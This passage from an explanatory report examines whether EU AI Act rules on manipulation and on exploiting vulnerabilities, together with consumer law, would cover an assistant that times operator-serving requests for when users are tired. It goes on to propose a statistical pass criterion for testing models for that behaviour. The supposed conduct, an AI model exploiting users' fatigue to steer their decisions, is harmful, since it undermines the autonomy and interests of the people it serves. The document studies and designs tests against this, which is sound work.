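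However, this prohibition applies only if the technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision. A company could argue that its assistant impaired nothing, since the user was already tired. The prohibition on exploiting vulnerabilities has no such requirement, because it protects people who are presumed to be less able to decide already. It fits the method better, but it leaves out tired users, whom the other prohibition could cover.

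Both prohibitions also require significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that a system is prohibited only if it meets every condition. Under the Commission's guidelines, effects count for more if they last, build up or reach many people, but the harm to each individual must still be significant. A ruinous loan might meet that requirement, but a small monthly subscription probably would not.

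Lawyers could disagree about how broadly these rules apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the rules' goal as preserving people's ability to make autonomous decisions, which would favour protecting tired users. But the Commission wants a narrow interpretation, because breaches carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

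EU consumer law may be a better fit for small purchases. According to the Commission's guidelines, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers unfair practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Authorities do not have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed. The Commission also cites a 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted that constraints such as cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions. It is an open question whether tiredness is another such constraint.

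*Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposal for governing humanlike AI, defines vulnerability by a person's situation rather than by a list of protected groups. It does not require the system to diagnose the person. This approach could cover someone who is worn out one night and fine the next day.

### Developers' rules and a pass mark

Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents that mention manipulation or related ideas, according to Akbulut and colleagues, and Google DeepMind reported results from its own manipulation tests when it released Gemini 3. DeepMind defines manipulation as bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning, which is broad enough to cover timed requests, but none of its eight cues concerns when a request is made. A developer could therefore prohibit exploiting tired users in principle and still never test for it.

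Evaluators can act on evidence of effects that fall short of significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues measured smaller effects because researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm in an experiment and because small harms to many people can add up. A timing test could apply a similar standard and fail a model if users' tiredness increases its operator-serving requests more than its user-serving ones.

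A model should pass only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its extra shift lies below a limit set in advance, such as two percentage points. If the true rate is 10% in all four groups, a model needs about 7,000 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of passing. Running a smaller test wouldn't help a developer, because the interval would usually be too wide for the model to pass. It would be a mistake to instead pass every model that shows no statistically significant extra shift, because a small enough test would then pass almost any model.
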